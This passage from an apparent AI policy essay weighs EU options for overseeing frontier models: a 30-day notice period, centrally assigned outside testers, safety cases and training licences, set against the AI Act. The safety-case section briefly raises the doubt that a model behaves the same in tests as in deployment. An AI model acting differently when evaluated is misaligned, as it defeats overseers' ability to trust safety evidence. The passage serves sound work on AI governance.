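Legislators could get part of the benefit of a licence without asking an authority to certify every model, for example by requiring a notice period. Large mergers in the EU already work this way. Companies must wait while the Commission examines the deal, normally for 25 working days at first, and can go ahead if the Commission misses its deadline. The provider of a frontier model could deliver its full risk report 30 days before release, and the AI Office could object within that time. To be useful, the rule should let officials pause the 30 days by identifying a gap in the evidence, as Kelsey did with thalidomide, because they would rarely object if they had to prove danger in that time.

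The cost would be tolerable. In the earlier example, a new model earned Anthropic an extra $65 million a week after computing costs, so a 30-day wait would cost about $280 million. Ignoring customers' losses, the wait would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by about three in 10,000. Including those losses would raise the reduction needed, perhaps several times over. Because the company can keep working on its next model during the wait, the delays would not accumulate across models. If five developers each released three models a year, the AI Office would usually have one or two notices open, which even its small safety unit could probably manage.

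Another option is outside testing, which the Hawley and Blumenthal bill would make compulsory without setting a pass mark. Its value depends on who chooses and pays the testers. Duflo and colleagues (2013) studied pollution inspectors in the Indian state of Gujarat. When factories picked and paid their own inspectors, the inspectors reported that 7 per cent of the factories broke the limit for dust and soot, while independent checks found that 59 per cent did. The researchers then assigned inspectors at random to some factories, paid them from a central fund and checked part of their work. Those inspectors reported far more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. Both American bills let developers choose their own evaluators. Assigning evaluators centrally would be a simple improvement, although AI has too few qualified testers for the assignment to be fully random.

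A third design is the safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain has required one for offshore oil platforms since the early 1990s, after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. For AI, Clymer and colleagues (2024) describe several forms the argument could take. A developer might show that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that its safeguards would stop it even if it tried, or that it would not try. The first argument is the easiest to test, but developers cannot keep using it as models improve. The third depends on a model behaving the same way in tests as in use, which is now doubtful.

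A safety case requires the company to explain why its evidence is enough, so a reviewer can attack the weakest step. But a company can also start by assuming that its model is safe and then write the case to support that conclusion. After a British military aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, an official review found that the aircraft's safety case had become a paperwork exercise because those who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe. A safety case for a frontier model would therefore need a reviewer whose job was to try to prove it wrong.

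The EU could introduce weaker versions of these designs without new legislation.

| Design | Possible under the present AI Act | Needs new legislation |
|---|---|---|
| Notice period | A revised Code of Practice in which signatories promise a full report 30 days before release | A ban on release during the period, for every provider |
| Outside testing | Evaluations by the AI Office or its appointed experts, and a stronger promise in the Code to use outside evaluators | A completed outside test as a condition of sale, with evaluators assigned centrally |
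| Safety case | A request for the provider's reasoning under Article 91, and a promise in the Code to write it as a safety case | Acceptance by the AI Office as a condition of release |
| Licence for training or internal use | Almost nothing | A narrower research exemption and a new power to refuse permission |

The entries in the middle column depend heavily on goodwill, because the Code is voluntary and, as Herbosch explains, the Commission's guidelines do not bind companies or courts either. Article 56 of the Act allows the Commission to write binding common rules if it finds the Code inadequate, but these can only spell out duties already in the Act. Article 55 requires companies to assess risk, but no reading of it requires them to wait for permission.

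A licence for training would be the hardest to add, because the AI Act rests mainly on the EU's power to regulate its internal market, and that power is a poor fit for models that will never be sold. A compulsory notice period before publishing the weights of systemic-risk models would be much easier to add. It would concern products entering the market and affect a few releases a year. It would also apply just before the weights become public, after which the Commission's power to withdraw a model no longer works.
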